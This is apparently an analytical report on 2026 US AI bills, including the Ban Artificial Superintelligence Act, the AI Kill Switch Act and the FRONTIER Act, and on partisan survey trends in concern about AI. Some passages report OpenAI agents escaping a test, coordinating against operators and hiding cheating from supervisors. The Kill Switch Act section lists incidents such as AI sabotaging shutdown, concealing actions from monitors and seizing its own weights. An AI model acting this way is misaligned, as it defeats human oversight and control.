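Whether any current model meets the first definition depends on which humans set the standard and what counts as a domain, and the sponsors' release leaves both open. The best models already outperform most people at programming and mathematics. A regulator who compared them with an average adult, and counted only work done at a computer, could plausibly find that some of them qualify, but none would if the regulator compared them with the leading expert in each field or counted nursing and plumbing. The second definition, about destroying or disempowering humanity,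 is even harder to apply because nobody can test for that capability directly. In the Hugging Face attack in July, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a test, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The attack shows that models can coordinate against their operators' wishes, but not that they could overthrow a government.

The clause on precursor characteristics is more likely to affect existing products. The agents in that attack tried to hide their cheating from their supervisors, which is deception in the ordinary sense. Tom's Guide says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. That seems right about the definition of superintelligence but may understate the effect of this clause. Much would depend on enforcement. The sponsors also want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company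 might be able to keep a model by removing them.

The threshold for the pause is low by current standards. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the bill's threshold. The pause would therefore stop work on successors to most leading models, although Casar stressed that it would not stop all AI.

An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, *S. 2938* (2025), uses stricter criteria. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced models and fine companies that refused at least $1 million a day. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times higher than in the Sanders and Casar bill. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill defines superintelligence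 as a system that can work autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds human cognition across most domains, and can potentially modify itself to escape human control. A system must meet all three conditions, so high intelligence alone would not qualify. Hawley and Blumenthal would have the government test such systems, whereas Sanders and Casar would ban them.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to slow down or shut off their own models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

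The government would not control the kill switch itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains the procedure in roughly four steps.

1. A "covered incident" occurs. Examples are a system that sabotages an instruction to shut down, conceals its actions from monitors or gains unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage also counts.
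2. The company reports the incident within 15 days.
3. The department issues an order in proportion to the danger. It might first tell the company to limit access, cut computing power or disable one capability, and require a full shutdown only if that is not enough.
4. The company carries out the order and preserves its records, and officials check compliance through audits or inspections.

Fines reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

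The law would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, that the company offers to outside users, and that earn it at least $500 million a year. Incidents during structured testing would not count. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill therefore might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which its sponsors cited when they introduced it, because the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The revenue test is based on the previous year's revenue, so it could also exclude newly released models unless regulators treated successive models as one product.

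Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) gives the libertarian case against the bill, including the concern that it is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. The dates don't really support that concern, since a draft of Congress's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a better argument in the same article. He doubts that officials could act fast enough to stop a cyberattack, and expects companies to do only what the rule requires, when they might otherwise have competed on safety.

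Steinhauser's group, which would not endorse the Sanders ban, supports the Kill Switch Act. The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, which both campaign against uncontrolled superintelligence, also support it, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

### The FRONTIER Act

On the same day in July, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill on the routine supervision of AI companies, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Developers of frontier models would have to disclose details of each model, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and let outside auditors check their work. The largest developers would have the heaviest duties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*,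 2026).

Private auditors would do most of the checking. The government would license competing verification organisations and could revoke the licence of one whose work proved unreliable, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model and supports the bill. Fathom also wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

The bill grew out of a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model would kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion, by helping to build a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight. Auditors would have visited every six months, and fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day, according to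 Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

Most of the opposition concerned the draft's preemption of state law. The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but states could still have regulated how people use AI. Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) that labour unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission rejected the draft within hours. The July bill would still bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas it covers.

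Obernolte's role makes the bill hard to classify by party. He has stayed close to Trump's movement, voted against certifying the 2020 election results and has had Trump's endorsement several times. Yet a commentary in the Los Angeles Times, *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), rated his bill the strongest regulation of AI yet to appear at the federal level. (Sanders and Casar had not yet announced theirs.)

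### What the administration has done

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, after the Senate rejected a moratorium on such laws and an attempt to add one to a defence bill failed. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so the order instead directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considers onerous.

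The technology industry welcomed the order, while Democrats and some Republicans in Trump's movement opposed it. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. Lieu's office replied that only Congress could set a national framework that preempts state laws. By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast.

In June Trump signed another order, creating a voluntary process for companies to share frontier models with the government before releasing them (ExecutiveGov, *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The government can have access for up to 30 days, and the order explicitly states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

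On 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, by using export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act said the department acted because the models could carry out cyberattacks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6.

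*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published in Lawfare, which covers national security law, describes the result as a licensing system in practice. That seems fair as far as incentives go, since a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for nearly three weeks has good reason to ask before it releases anything. But applicants for an ordinary licence can read the criteria and usually appeal against a refusal. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, The Information, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether it treats companies alike, which matters because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

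The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged the designation in court. Several lawmakers, including Democratic senators Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand, responded with bills, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

Abroad, the administration argues against new regulators. At a meeting on 1 and 2 September, all members of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed principles that advise governments to apply existing sector rules rather than create AI-specific bodies. Two senior Trump officials co-hosted the meeting, Forkast reported. The day after it ended, Sanders and Casar announced their bill, which would create a new regulator.

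### Research money and data centres

Many AI bills would help the industry, and these attract much less attention. One would let the National Science Foundation award prizes for using AI to solve major problems (BillTrack50, *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*). Another would support research and develop standards and evaluation tools (BillTrack50, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*). A third would establish a national resource for AI research (FastDemocracy, *S 4441*).

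Obernolte and Trahan also split their June draft into separate bills, and the House Science Committee approved its share of them in July. The bills cover subjects such as research funding, teacher training and workforce programmes. None had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, when Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow", according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Even bills that few people oppose have moved slowly, so the failure of stricter bills to advance is weak evidence that partisan conflict is blocking them.

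Sanders introduced a separate moratorium bill in the Senate on 25 March 2026, with support from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in the House. It would stop the construction and upgrading of large AI data centres until Congress passes a law that expressly lifts the moratorium (Washington Examiner, *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*). That law would have to provide for federal safety reviews, protection for workers and the environment, and the consent of local communities. The bill would also block exports of key AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, according to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*.

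Unlike the pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, this moratorium limits how much computing power the industry can add, whatever the purpose. Companies could keep training frontier models in their existing data centres. The moratorium also appeals to people who have no view on superintelligence but dislike the noise or the electricity bills. Steve Bannon, on the right, has sided with Sanders against data centres.

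### Governors and possible presidential candidates

States have gone further than Congress, and the federal preemption proposals are largely about state laws. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier safety. California also requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and companies to watermark some AI content. Trahan's office listed both requirements among the rules that the June draft would at least partly override.

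Some governors are also possible candidates for president in 2028. Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, signed California's frontier safety law in 2025. Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, announced a plan to regulate AI on 22 September, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, had proposed his "AI bill of rights" nine months earlier. A governor who wants to regulate AI has a practical reason to oppose preemption, whichever party proposes it.

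### Support and opposition by party

| Proposal | Sponsors' parties | Instrument | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Independent, Democratic | Ban, pause, approval before release | In committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Democratic, Republican | Emergency shutdown orders | House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Republican, Democratic | Published safety plans, outside audits, limits on state laws | House Energy and Commerce Committee; changes proposed |
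| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Republican, Democratic | Compulsory federal testing | Not passed |
| Data centre moratorium (S. 4214) | Independent, Democratic | Halt to construction | Not passed |
| Research and training bills from the June draft | Republican, Democratic | Funding and education | Through House Science Committee; not passed |
| Order on state AI laws, December 2025 | Republican administration | Lawsuits, withheld funds | Stalled by June 2026 |
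| Framework for early access, June 2026 | Republican administration | Voluntary sharing of models | Created; details withheld |
| Action against two Anthropic models | Republican administration | Export controls | Ended 1 July |

Only politicians on the left have proposed the two moratoria. Members of both parties have jointly sponsored bills on testing, audits and emergency powers, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, has included a similar federal testing programme in her own framework (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn). In early September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up the pending oversight bills.

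Both parties are internally divided over preemption. Many Republican governors opposed the 2025 moratorium, but that September Republican congressman Michael Baumgartner introduced a bill for a temporary one (*American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act*, 2025). Among Democrats, Trahan co-wrote a draft that a commission of House Democrats rejected. Lieu said in December 2025 that federal rules could override state ones once Congress had set a reasonable standard.

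Sponsorship is an imperfect measure of support, because a bill needs only one sponsor from each party to count as bipartisan, and most of one party may still oppose it. The Republican leadership did not bring any of these bills to a vote before the election.

### After the midterms

Democrats will control the House from January 2027. On 18 November, House Democrats elected Lieu as caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post. He wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the current session ends on 3 January, when any bill that has not passed lapses and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

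The argument over preemption has also shifted. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would set a federal "floor", overriding weaker state laws but keeping more protective ones. She had not released the text by 26 November, and it was unclear whether Obernolte would stay on as a partner. Lieu is drafting his own bill, which would set a floor for testing, auditing and disclosure, and says he would reject any bill that stops states from going further. A floor would remove much of what the industry hoped to gain from a single national standard, since companies would still have to follow the strictest state's rules.

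Sanders and Casar had said that their ban should be a top priority if Democrats won back Congress. The Democrats' new position in the House makes a hearing more likely. The bill is still unlikely to pass while Trump can veto it, and Lieu and Trahan are working on much milder bills.

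## How officials' statements can change opinion: theory and the case of climate change

A president's post can change a voter's opinion only if the voter hears about it and accepts it. People who follow politics closely are the most likely to hear about it, but also the most likely to reject a message from the other side. John Zaller, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, based an influential model on this tension.

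### Zaller's model

Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* starts from the premise that people rarely have fixed attitudes on specific issues. When a pollster asks, they put together an answer from whatever is most on their minds. Magazinnik's *Microfoundations of Public Opinion* lists the four axioms of Zaller's model.

1. Reception: the more a person engages with an issue, the more likely that person is to come across political messages about it and understand them.
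2. Resistance: people tend to resist arguments that clash with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash.
3. Accessibility: people recall a consideration more easily if they have thought about it recently.
4. Response: people answer survey questions by averaging the considerations that come to mind.

Political scientists call this the Receive-Accept-Sample model, because people "sample" from the considerations in their heads. For a single message, the first two steps give a simple formula:

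chance of change = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

Suppose half of each party's voters think AI is a serious danger. The president then calls the danger a hoax, and no prominent Republican disagrees. The table uses invented figures and divides voters into three equal groups by how closely they follow politics. "Change" means that a worried person stops being worried.

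| Attention to politics | Hear the message | Republicans who accept it | Republicans who change | Democrats who accept it | Democrats who change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 8% |
| Middle | 60% | 50% | 30% | 25% | 15% |
| High | 90% | 50% | 45% | 5% | 4.5% |

On average, 28% of worried Republicans and 9% of worried Democrats change their minds. The share who are worried falls from 50% in both parties to about 36% among Republicans and 45% among Democrats, a gap of nearly 10 points. The most attentive Republicans change most. Among Democrats, those who pay moderate attention change most, because inattentive Democrats seldom hear the message and attentive ones nearly always reject it.

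Suppose that some Republican senators say publicly that the danger is real. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended the model to cases like this, in which people hear two opposing messages. Suppose that 5% of the least attentive Republicans, 30% of the middle group and 80% of the most attentive hear the senators, and that half of those who hear them accept what they say. Assume that anyone who accepts both messages stays worried, and that within each group hearing one message doesn't affect the chance of hearing the other. The chance of change among the most attentive Republicans then falls from 45% to 27%, which is 45% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5). In the middle group it falls only from 30% to 25.5%, and in the least attentive group it hardly falls.

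With the dissent, about 40% of Republicans remain worried, compared with 36% without it. Roughly four-fifths of the difference comes from the most attentive third. Dissent therefore has little effect on the average voter unless it reaches about as many people as the president's message. The Republican lawmakers who told MS NOW in September 2026 that they took AI's risks seriously may not have reached many Republican voters, because the channel's audience leans left.

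The best evidence for the model comes from cases in which people with similar politics but different levels of knowledge moved in opposite directions. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) gives an example from the Vietnam War. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war, while highly informed liberals turned against it. Zaller argues that the pro-war message was much louder, and only the best informed had picked up the new antiwar message. It would be hard to explain why moderately informed liberals first became more supportive if liberals had simply been reasoning from the facts of the war.

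Zaller also cites surveys on the budget deficit. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit an important problem when George W. Bush, a Republican, was president, but this reversed under Barack Obama. The differences were largest among the well informed, as the model predicts, though he acknowledges that these surveys did not directly measure the effect of political messages.

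### Four accounts of what a "hoax" statement does

The model does not explain why people accept or reject a message. There are at least four accounts of how Trump's "hoax" posts could relate to public opinion, and more than one could be true.

People may follow their own leader. In *Follow the Leader?*, Lenz compared citizens' views before and after campaigns, wars and economic shocks, and found that people often choose a politician first and then adopt that politician's views. Taking cues from politicians saves effort on issues where few people understand the science, according to *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021), but the cues can be unreliable. On this account, Republicans would become less worried after a Republican leader's post calling climate change a hoax, while Democrats would hardly change their views.

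It is less clear how much such borrowed opinions matter. Lenz found that voters who had adopted their party's position gave it little weight when they voted. As Zaller summarises it, they "parrot the party line, but do not vote it". A Republican could tell a pollster that AI danger is a hoax and still vote against a candidate who wants a data centre nearby.

People may also react against the other party. If so, a "hoax" post would make Democrats more worried, while Republicans would react mainly to warnings from Democrats. Trump's posts could produce both reactions, since indy100's *Trump calls AI concerns a 'hoax'* quotes one that attributes the AI "hoax" to the "Radical Left". The most prominent warnings that week had come from the heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei, but the post gave Republicans a reason to associate those warnings with Democrats.

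If people learn mostly from events and arguments, the speaker's party matters less. In that case, news that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face should have worried people in both parties. Trump's posts also made arguments about the companies' motives and about China, which could have reassured some people in both parties. An experiment by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) supports this account. In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, they found that arguments still persuaded people whose own party's leader took the opposite view. But Adam Berinsky also compared the effects of casualties and party cues on American support for wars from the Second World War to Iraq, and according to Zaller the results largely favoured cues.

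Finally, officials may be adapting to voters, a possibility Zaller now thinks his book neglected. Politicians choose positions partly by guessing what the public will want, so their statements may match voters' opinions without having influenced them. Politicians may care less about current polls than about "latent opinion", meaning what voters will think later, once a policy has succeeded or failed. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy privately thought that the United States could not stay in Vietnam, but also that voters would punish him if it fell to communism. Polls at the time did not show so strong a commitment to Vietnam.

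A Republican senator could make a similar calculation about AI. Few voters rank it among their main concerns, but after a serious accident they might ask who had warned them. Data centres are a simpler case because the opposition is already visible. City Journal's *Building Public Support for Artificial Intelligence*, which argues for wider use of AI, reports that opposition to a local data centre rose by more than 30 percentage points in under a year, to about seven in ten Americans. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on permits for large data centres. Maine's legislature also passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it.

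Trump is hard to fit into this account. He was defending data centres a month after a Heatmap survey, cited by The New Republic, found that 75% of the public opposed having them in their communities.

| Account | Republicans after a "hoax" post | Democrats after a "hoax" post | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following one's leader | Less worried | Little change | Republicans don't move |
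| Reacting against the other party | Little change, or less worried if they link the warnings to Democrats | More worried | Democrats don't move |
| Learning from events and arguments | Same direction as Democrats | Same direction as Republicans | The parties move apart after hearing the same news |
| Officials adapting to voters | Little change | Little change | Opinion shifts only after officials speak |

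A wider partisan gap after the posts would fit either following or reacting, so telling them apart requires knowing which party moved and when. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) is based on a survey from June, three months before the posts. Since 2023, concern had already risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Trump's September statements cannot have caused these changes, but earlier statements could have. The pattern is roughly what Zaller's model predicts if strongly ideological people also pay the most attention to politics.

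People can also respond to a cue by leaving their party. Zaller reviews research on abortion which found that, as the parties took opposing positions in the 1990s, well-informed partisans who cared little about the issue tended to adopt their party's view. Some of those who cared a lot changed their view, and others changed party. If Republicans worried about AI left their party over it, they would add to the party switching that already makes partisan gaps hard to interpret.

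### What makes a new issue partisan

Voters can't follow or oppose a party's position until the party has one. Jacobson and colleagues studied a period when neither party had a settled position on AI. In their small survey of state legislators, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The researchers also examined the hearings and votes behind four sets of state rules passed between 2019 and 2022. From the survey and these cases, they identified four "partisan triggers".

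One trigger of politicisation is how people define the problem. In 2019, Idaho's legislature considered a bill on algorithms that help judges decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the algorithms could be racially biased, which opponents disputed. When supporters argued instead that nobody could see how the algorithms worked, the Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously. The researchers conclude that legislators cooperate more easily on a problem that seems new than on one the parties already fight about.

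In 2026, several Republican senators took seriously the new problem of an AI system escaping its test environment. Trump instead linked it to the older dispute over climate change. According to the Hindustan Times, he wrote that those who warn about AI and data centres are "the same people" who had warned about climate change. By emphasising China, he also presented falling behind as the main danger. Goddard notes that Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise staying ahead.

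The choice of policy tool can also trigger politicisation. In 2019, both parties in Illinois supported a law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews and to obtain their consent. Two years later, an amendment requiring some employers to report the race of applicants and hires passed, but a small group of Republicans voted against it. In the survey, 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans preferred formal regulation to looser forms of oversight.

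This partly fits the bills of 2026. No Republican sponsored the Sanders and Casar ban, while bills on testing and audits had sponsors from both parties. But Republicans also sponsored some tough measures, such as the AI Kill Switch Act. A better explanation may be that the Kill Switch Act gives powers to an existing department, while Sanders and Casar want to create a new one. Support for expanding the government's capacity and expertise in AI was 31 points lower among Republican legislators in the survey than among Democrats.

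Who joins the debate also matters. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on AI in insurance pricing set ten insurance associations against twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups, with no academics present, and it passed on a party-line vote. A bill the following year restricted facial recognition by police and schools. Six academics supported it, only two witnesses opposed it, and it won some Republican votes, although policing might seem a harder subject than insurance.

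Republican legislators also gave much more weight than Democrats to the views of private companies. This suggests that Republicans would listen when Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for a slower pace, which may be partly why Trump and David Sacks spent so much effort attacking the companies' motives. But the industry is a less reliable cue here than it was in Colorado, because Jensen Huang and others in the business took Trump's side.

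The last trigger is the policy area to which politicians attach an issue. Democratic and Republican legislators had similar views of self-driving cars, but 65% of Democrats and only 29% of Republicans thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits. Politicians can choose the area that suits them, which the researchers call "subsystem shopping". In Colorado, supporters of the facial recognition bill made it partly about schools rather than purely about crime. In 2026 the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic put AI into military policy, where the parties already differed. Trump's climate comparison put it into environmental policy, where they differ even more. Josh Hawley treated AI as a product liability issue, which makes it easier for a Republican to support strict rules without arguing about human extinction.

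The four triggers help to organise what happened, but the evidence for them is limited. The case studies cover only measures that became law, so they can't show how partisanship stops a bill from passing. The researchers also warn that early agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accept light rules to avoid heavier ones and Democrats accept them as a first step. The FRONTIER Act could be an example, since its Republican and Democratic sponsors may later disagree over state laws.

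### The precedent of climate change

Climate change is the obvious precedent for AI. Trump has repeatedly compared the two, and researchers have had time to investigate why Republicans have become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) found stronger evidence that Republicans were reacting against Democrats than that they were following Republican politicians.

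They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and annually from 1986. They then used a computer to analyse news coverage for possible influences on scepticism, including messages from politicians in each party. Messages from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in scepticism, including among Republicans. This suggests that Democrats who publicly urged people to take climate change seriously may have made some Republicans take it less seriously.

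An essay from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours technological answers to environmental problems, argues that Republicans mostly heard about the dangers of climate change from politicians whose party and ideology they disliked. It also argues that coverage in mainstream conservative outlets was more mixed than people usually assume. The newspaper study by Chinn, Hart and Soroka fits this explanation, since it found that politicians appeared more often in climate coverage over time and scientists less often.

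Trends over time can mislead because other things changed in the same years. The recession of 2008–09, for example, may have made people less willing to hear about costly climate policies. Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The experiment is much better evidence of cause and effect than the trends are, although its participants were not a representative sample.

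Two other climate studies found nearly opposite reactions to a Republican taking office. Meyer (2018), in *Political Parties and Climate Change Skepticism*, compared states where a Republican had narrowly won the governorship with states where a Republican had narrowly lost. Luck largely decides very close elections, so the states should otherwise be similar. A Republican victory made Republican residents 11 to 16 percentage points less likely to believe in global warming but had no such effect on Democrats, which looks like people following their own party's leader. *Backlash or reinforcement?* examined Trump's first inauguration in 2017 and found that belief in climate change appeared to strengthen among Democrats and independents but hardly changed among Republicans.

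These results are compatible if people respond to a cue only when they learn something new from it. By 2017 Republicans had heard their party's doubts about climate change for years, and Trump's views were well known, so they may have learned little from his inauguration. By June 2026, in contrast, many people had probably not yet learned where their party stood on AI. About half of each party's supporters were more concerned than excited about it, so opinion in either party could move in either direction. Party cues could therefore affect opinion about AI more than opinion about climate change today.

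### How far the comparison holds

AI risk resembles climate change in the ways that make people rely on party cues. The worst outcomes are in the future, and few voters can assess the technical evidence. The proposed remedies restrict a large industry and give more power to government, which many conservatives dislike whatever the problem. Opponents can also argue that restraint at home is pointless if China does not join in.

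The most important difference from climate change is who is giving the warnings. Prominent AI company heads have asked for limits on their own industry, which oil companies seldom did. If people learn from arguments, this should make the warnings more persuasive, since a company that asks for costly rules seems to be speaking against its own interest. Trump tries to counter this point by voicing suspicion that the companies have a hidden motive. Having company heads give the warnings should also weaken any backlash among Republicans, because the speakers are not Democratic politicians. But if people mainly follow their own leader, it makes little difference who else is speaking. The advantage could also disappear if Democrats repeat the companies' warnings so often that Republicans come to see them as a Democratic cause.

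Divisions within the parties matter most if people follow their leaders, because mixed cues are harder to follow. City Journal describes part of the right as among AI's most determined opponents, while the left includes both technology optimists and people worried about jobs and corporate power. City Journal also cites research by the polling firm Echelon Insights that sorts Americans into seven "tribes" by their views of technology, energy and finance. The two tribes most favourable to AI, one of them largely Republican, make up 30% of voters. Mihm (2026) suggests in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet* that the issue could bring the parties' voters together, though he worries about groupthink.

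But such divisions may not last. Republican scepticism about climate change grew over decades, and Jacobson and colleagues found that cooperation on AI had already become harder as lobbying grew more organised and legislators moved on to stronger rules. If officials adapt to voters, the divisions are more likely to last, because Republican politicians have little reason to defend data centres that most of their constituents oppose.

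People also use AI themselves, whereas they can't directly observe the global climate. If they learn from experience, this should matter a great deal, but only for some questions. A translator who loses work to a chatbot can form a view about AI and jobs without hearing from politicians. But she learns very little from using it about whether a future system could escape human control, so she may still rely on politicians for that. Personal stakes could also make people resist their party, as they did with abortion. In data that Zaller cites, views on abortion were almost as stable between 1982 and 1997 as party loyalty. There is little reason to think that most people's views of AI are that firm yet.

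Merkley and Stecula's data cover nearly thirty years of argument about climate change, while Trump's campaign against AI warnings began only in September 2026. People polled in the following weeks would have had the posts, the companies' warnings and the attack on Hugging Face fresh in their minds. Under Zaller's model, their answers would depend heavily on what they had heard most recently, so even a large shift in opinion could fade once the news turned to other subjects.

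## Repeated surveys of how worried each party's voters are

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in every year from 2021 to 2024. By June 2026 Democrats were more worried, three months before Trump called the warnings a hoax. The change is visible because a few organisations have asked new samples the same question over several years. Our World in Data, which publishes long-run statistics, notes that such comparable data are rare for AI because most surveys measure opinion at only one point in time.

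### Pew's series since 2021

Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The table gives the percentage of each party's supporters, including people who lean toward the party, who were more concerned.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap (Republican minus Democratic) |
|---|---|---|---|
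| 2021 | 45 | 31 | +14 |
| 2022 | 45 | 31 | +14 |
| 2023 | 59 | 46 | +13 |
| 2024 | 55 | 46 | +9 |
| 2025 | 50 | 51 | −1 |
| 2026 | 49 | 56 | −7 |

Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT came into wide use, concern rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, so the gap hardly changed. One would expect this if people in both parties were reacting to the same news. After 2023, concern in the two parties moved in opposite directions.

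The gap went from +13 to −7, a swing of 20 points. Each party contributed half of it, since concern fell by 10 points among Republicans and rose by 10 among Democrats. But they did not move at the same time:

2023 to 2025: 9 (Republican fall) + 5 (Democratic rise) = 14 points

2025 to 2026: 1 (Republican fall) + 5 (Democratic rise) = 6 points

Nearly all of the fall in Republican concern had therefore happened by June 2025, while Democratic concern kept rising. Republican concern had already dropped by 4 points in 2024, when Joe Biden was still president. Democratic concern did not change that year and rose only after Trump returned to office.

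Some of these changes are too small to be strong evidence. Pew interviewed 5,023 adults in 2025, according to Anderson and Bishop, which means somewhat over 2,000 supporters of each party. With samples that size, the margin of error is roughly 3.5 points for the change in one party's figure and 5 points for the change in the gap between parties. The 20-point swing in the gap is far larger than that, but the 6-point swing in the last year and the early Republican fall of 4 points only just exceed their margins.

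Republicans who stopped being mainly concerned about AI mostly became equally concerned and excited. The share of Republicans in that group rose from 31% to 40% between 2023 and 2026, while the share who were mainly excited rose only from 9% to 10%. Among Democrats, both shares fell.

A rough calculation suggests that the 18-point rise among liberal Democrats and the 14-point fall among conservative Republicans are enough to explain the whole change. Gallup's figures suggest that 59% of Democrats are liberal and 77% of Republicans are conservative. If so, the shifts in these two groups alone would move each party's total by about 11 points.

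Pew's question about jobs shows a similar swing, but almost all of it came from Democrats. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In 2026 the figures were 68% and 75%, so the Republican-minus-Democratic gap went from +12 to −7 points. During the same two years, the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited about AI fell by 6 points. Some Republicans evidently became more comfortable with AI while still expecting it to lead to fewer jobs.

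### YouGov's question about the end of humanity

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives feared that AI could wipe out humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. The gap between the two groups again shifted by 20 points, but in this case almost all of the change was among liberals.

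| Question | Period | Change on the right | Change on the left | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited (by party) | 2023–2026 | −10 | +10 | 20 |
| Pew: AI will lead to fewer jobs (by party) | 2024–2026 | −2 | +17 | 19 |
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end humanity (by ideology) | 2023–2026 | −1 | +19 | 20 |

The most likely reason Pew's main series differs from YouGov's is that they ask different questions. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement. A Republican who finds a chatbot useful at work might move from "more concerned" to "equally concerned and excited" without thinking extinction any less likely. YouGov asks about one outcome and doesn't ask people to consider benefits. This would also explain why Republicans' expectations about jobs barely changed.

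YouGov groups people by ideology and Pew does so by party in its main series, but this probably doesn't explain why their results differ. Pew found the largest fall in concern among conservative Republicans, so grouping by ideology should have made a decline on the right easier to see.

The survey methods may matter more. Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, whereas YouGov selects respondents from people who volunteered for its panel and weights them to resemble the population. If volunteers differ from other people in the same way every year, this would distort the measured level of concern more than the trend. Sample size is a bigger problem. A YouGov survey in June 2025 had 1,112 respondents and a margin of error of about 4 points. A survey of that size could easily miss a 5-point fall in concern among conservatives, but would be unlikely to miss a 19-point rise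 among liberals.

YouGov also collected its latest figures later than Pew, in September rather than June, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and during a month of public warnings. Conservatives might have become less worried about extinction by the summer and then more worried again.

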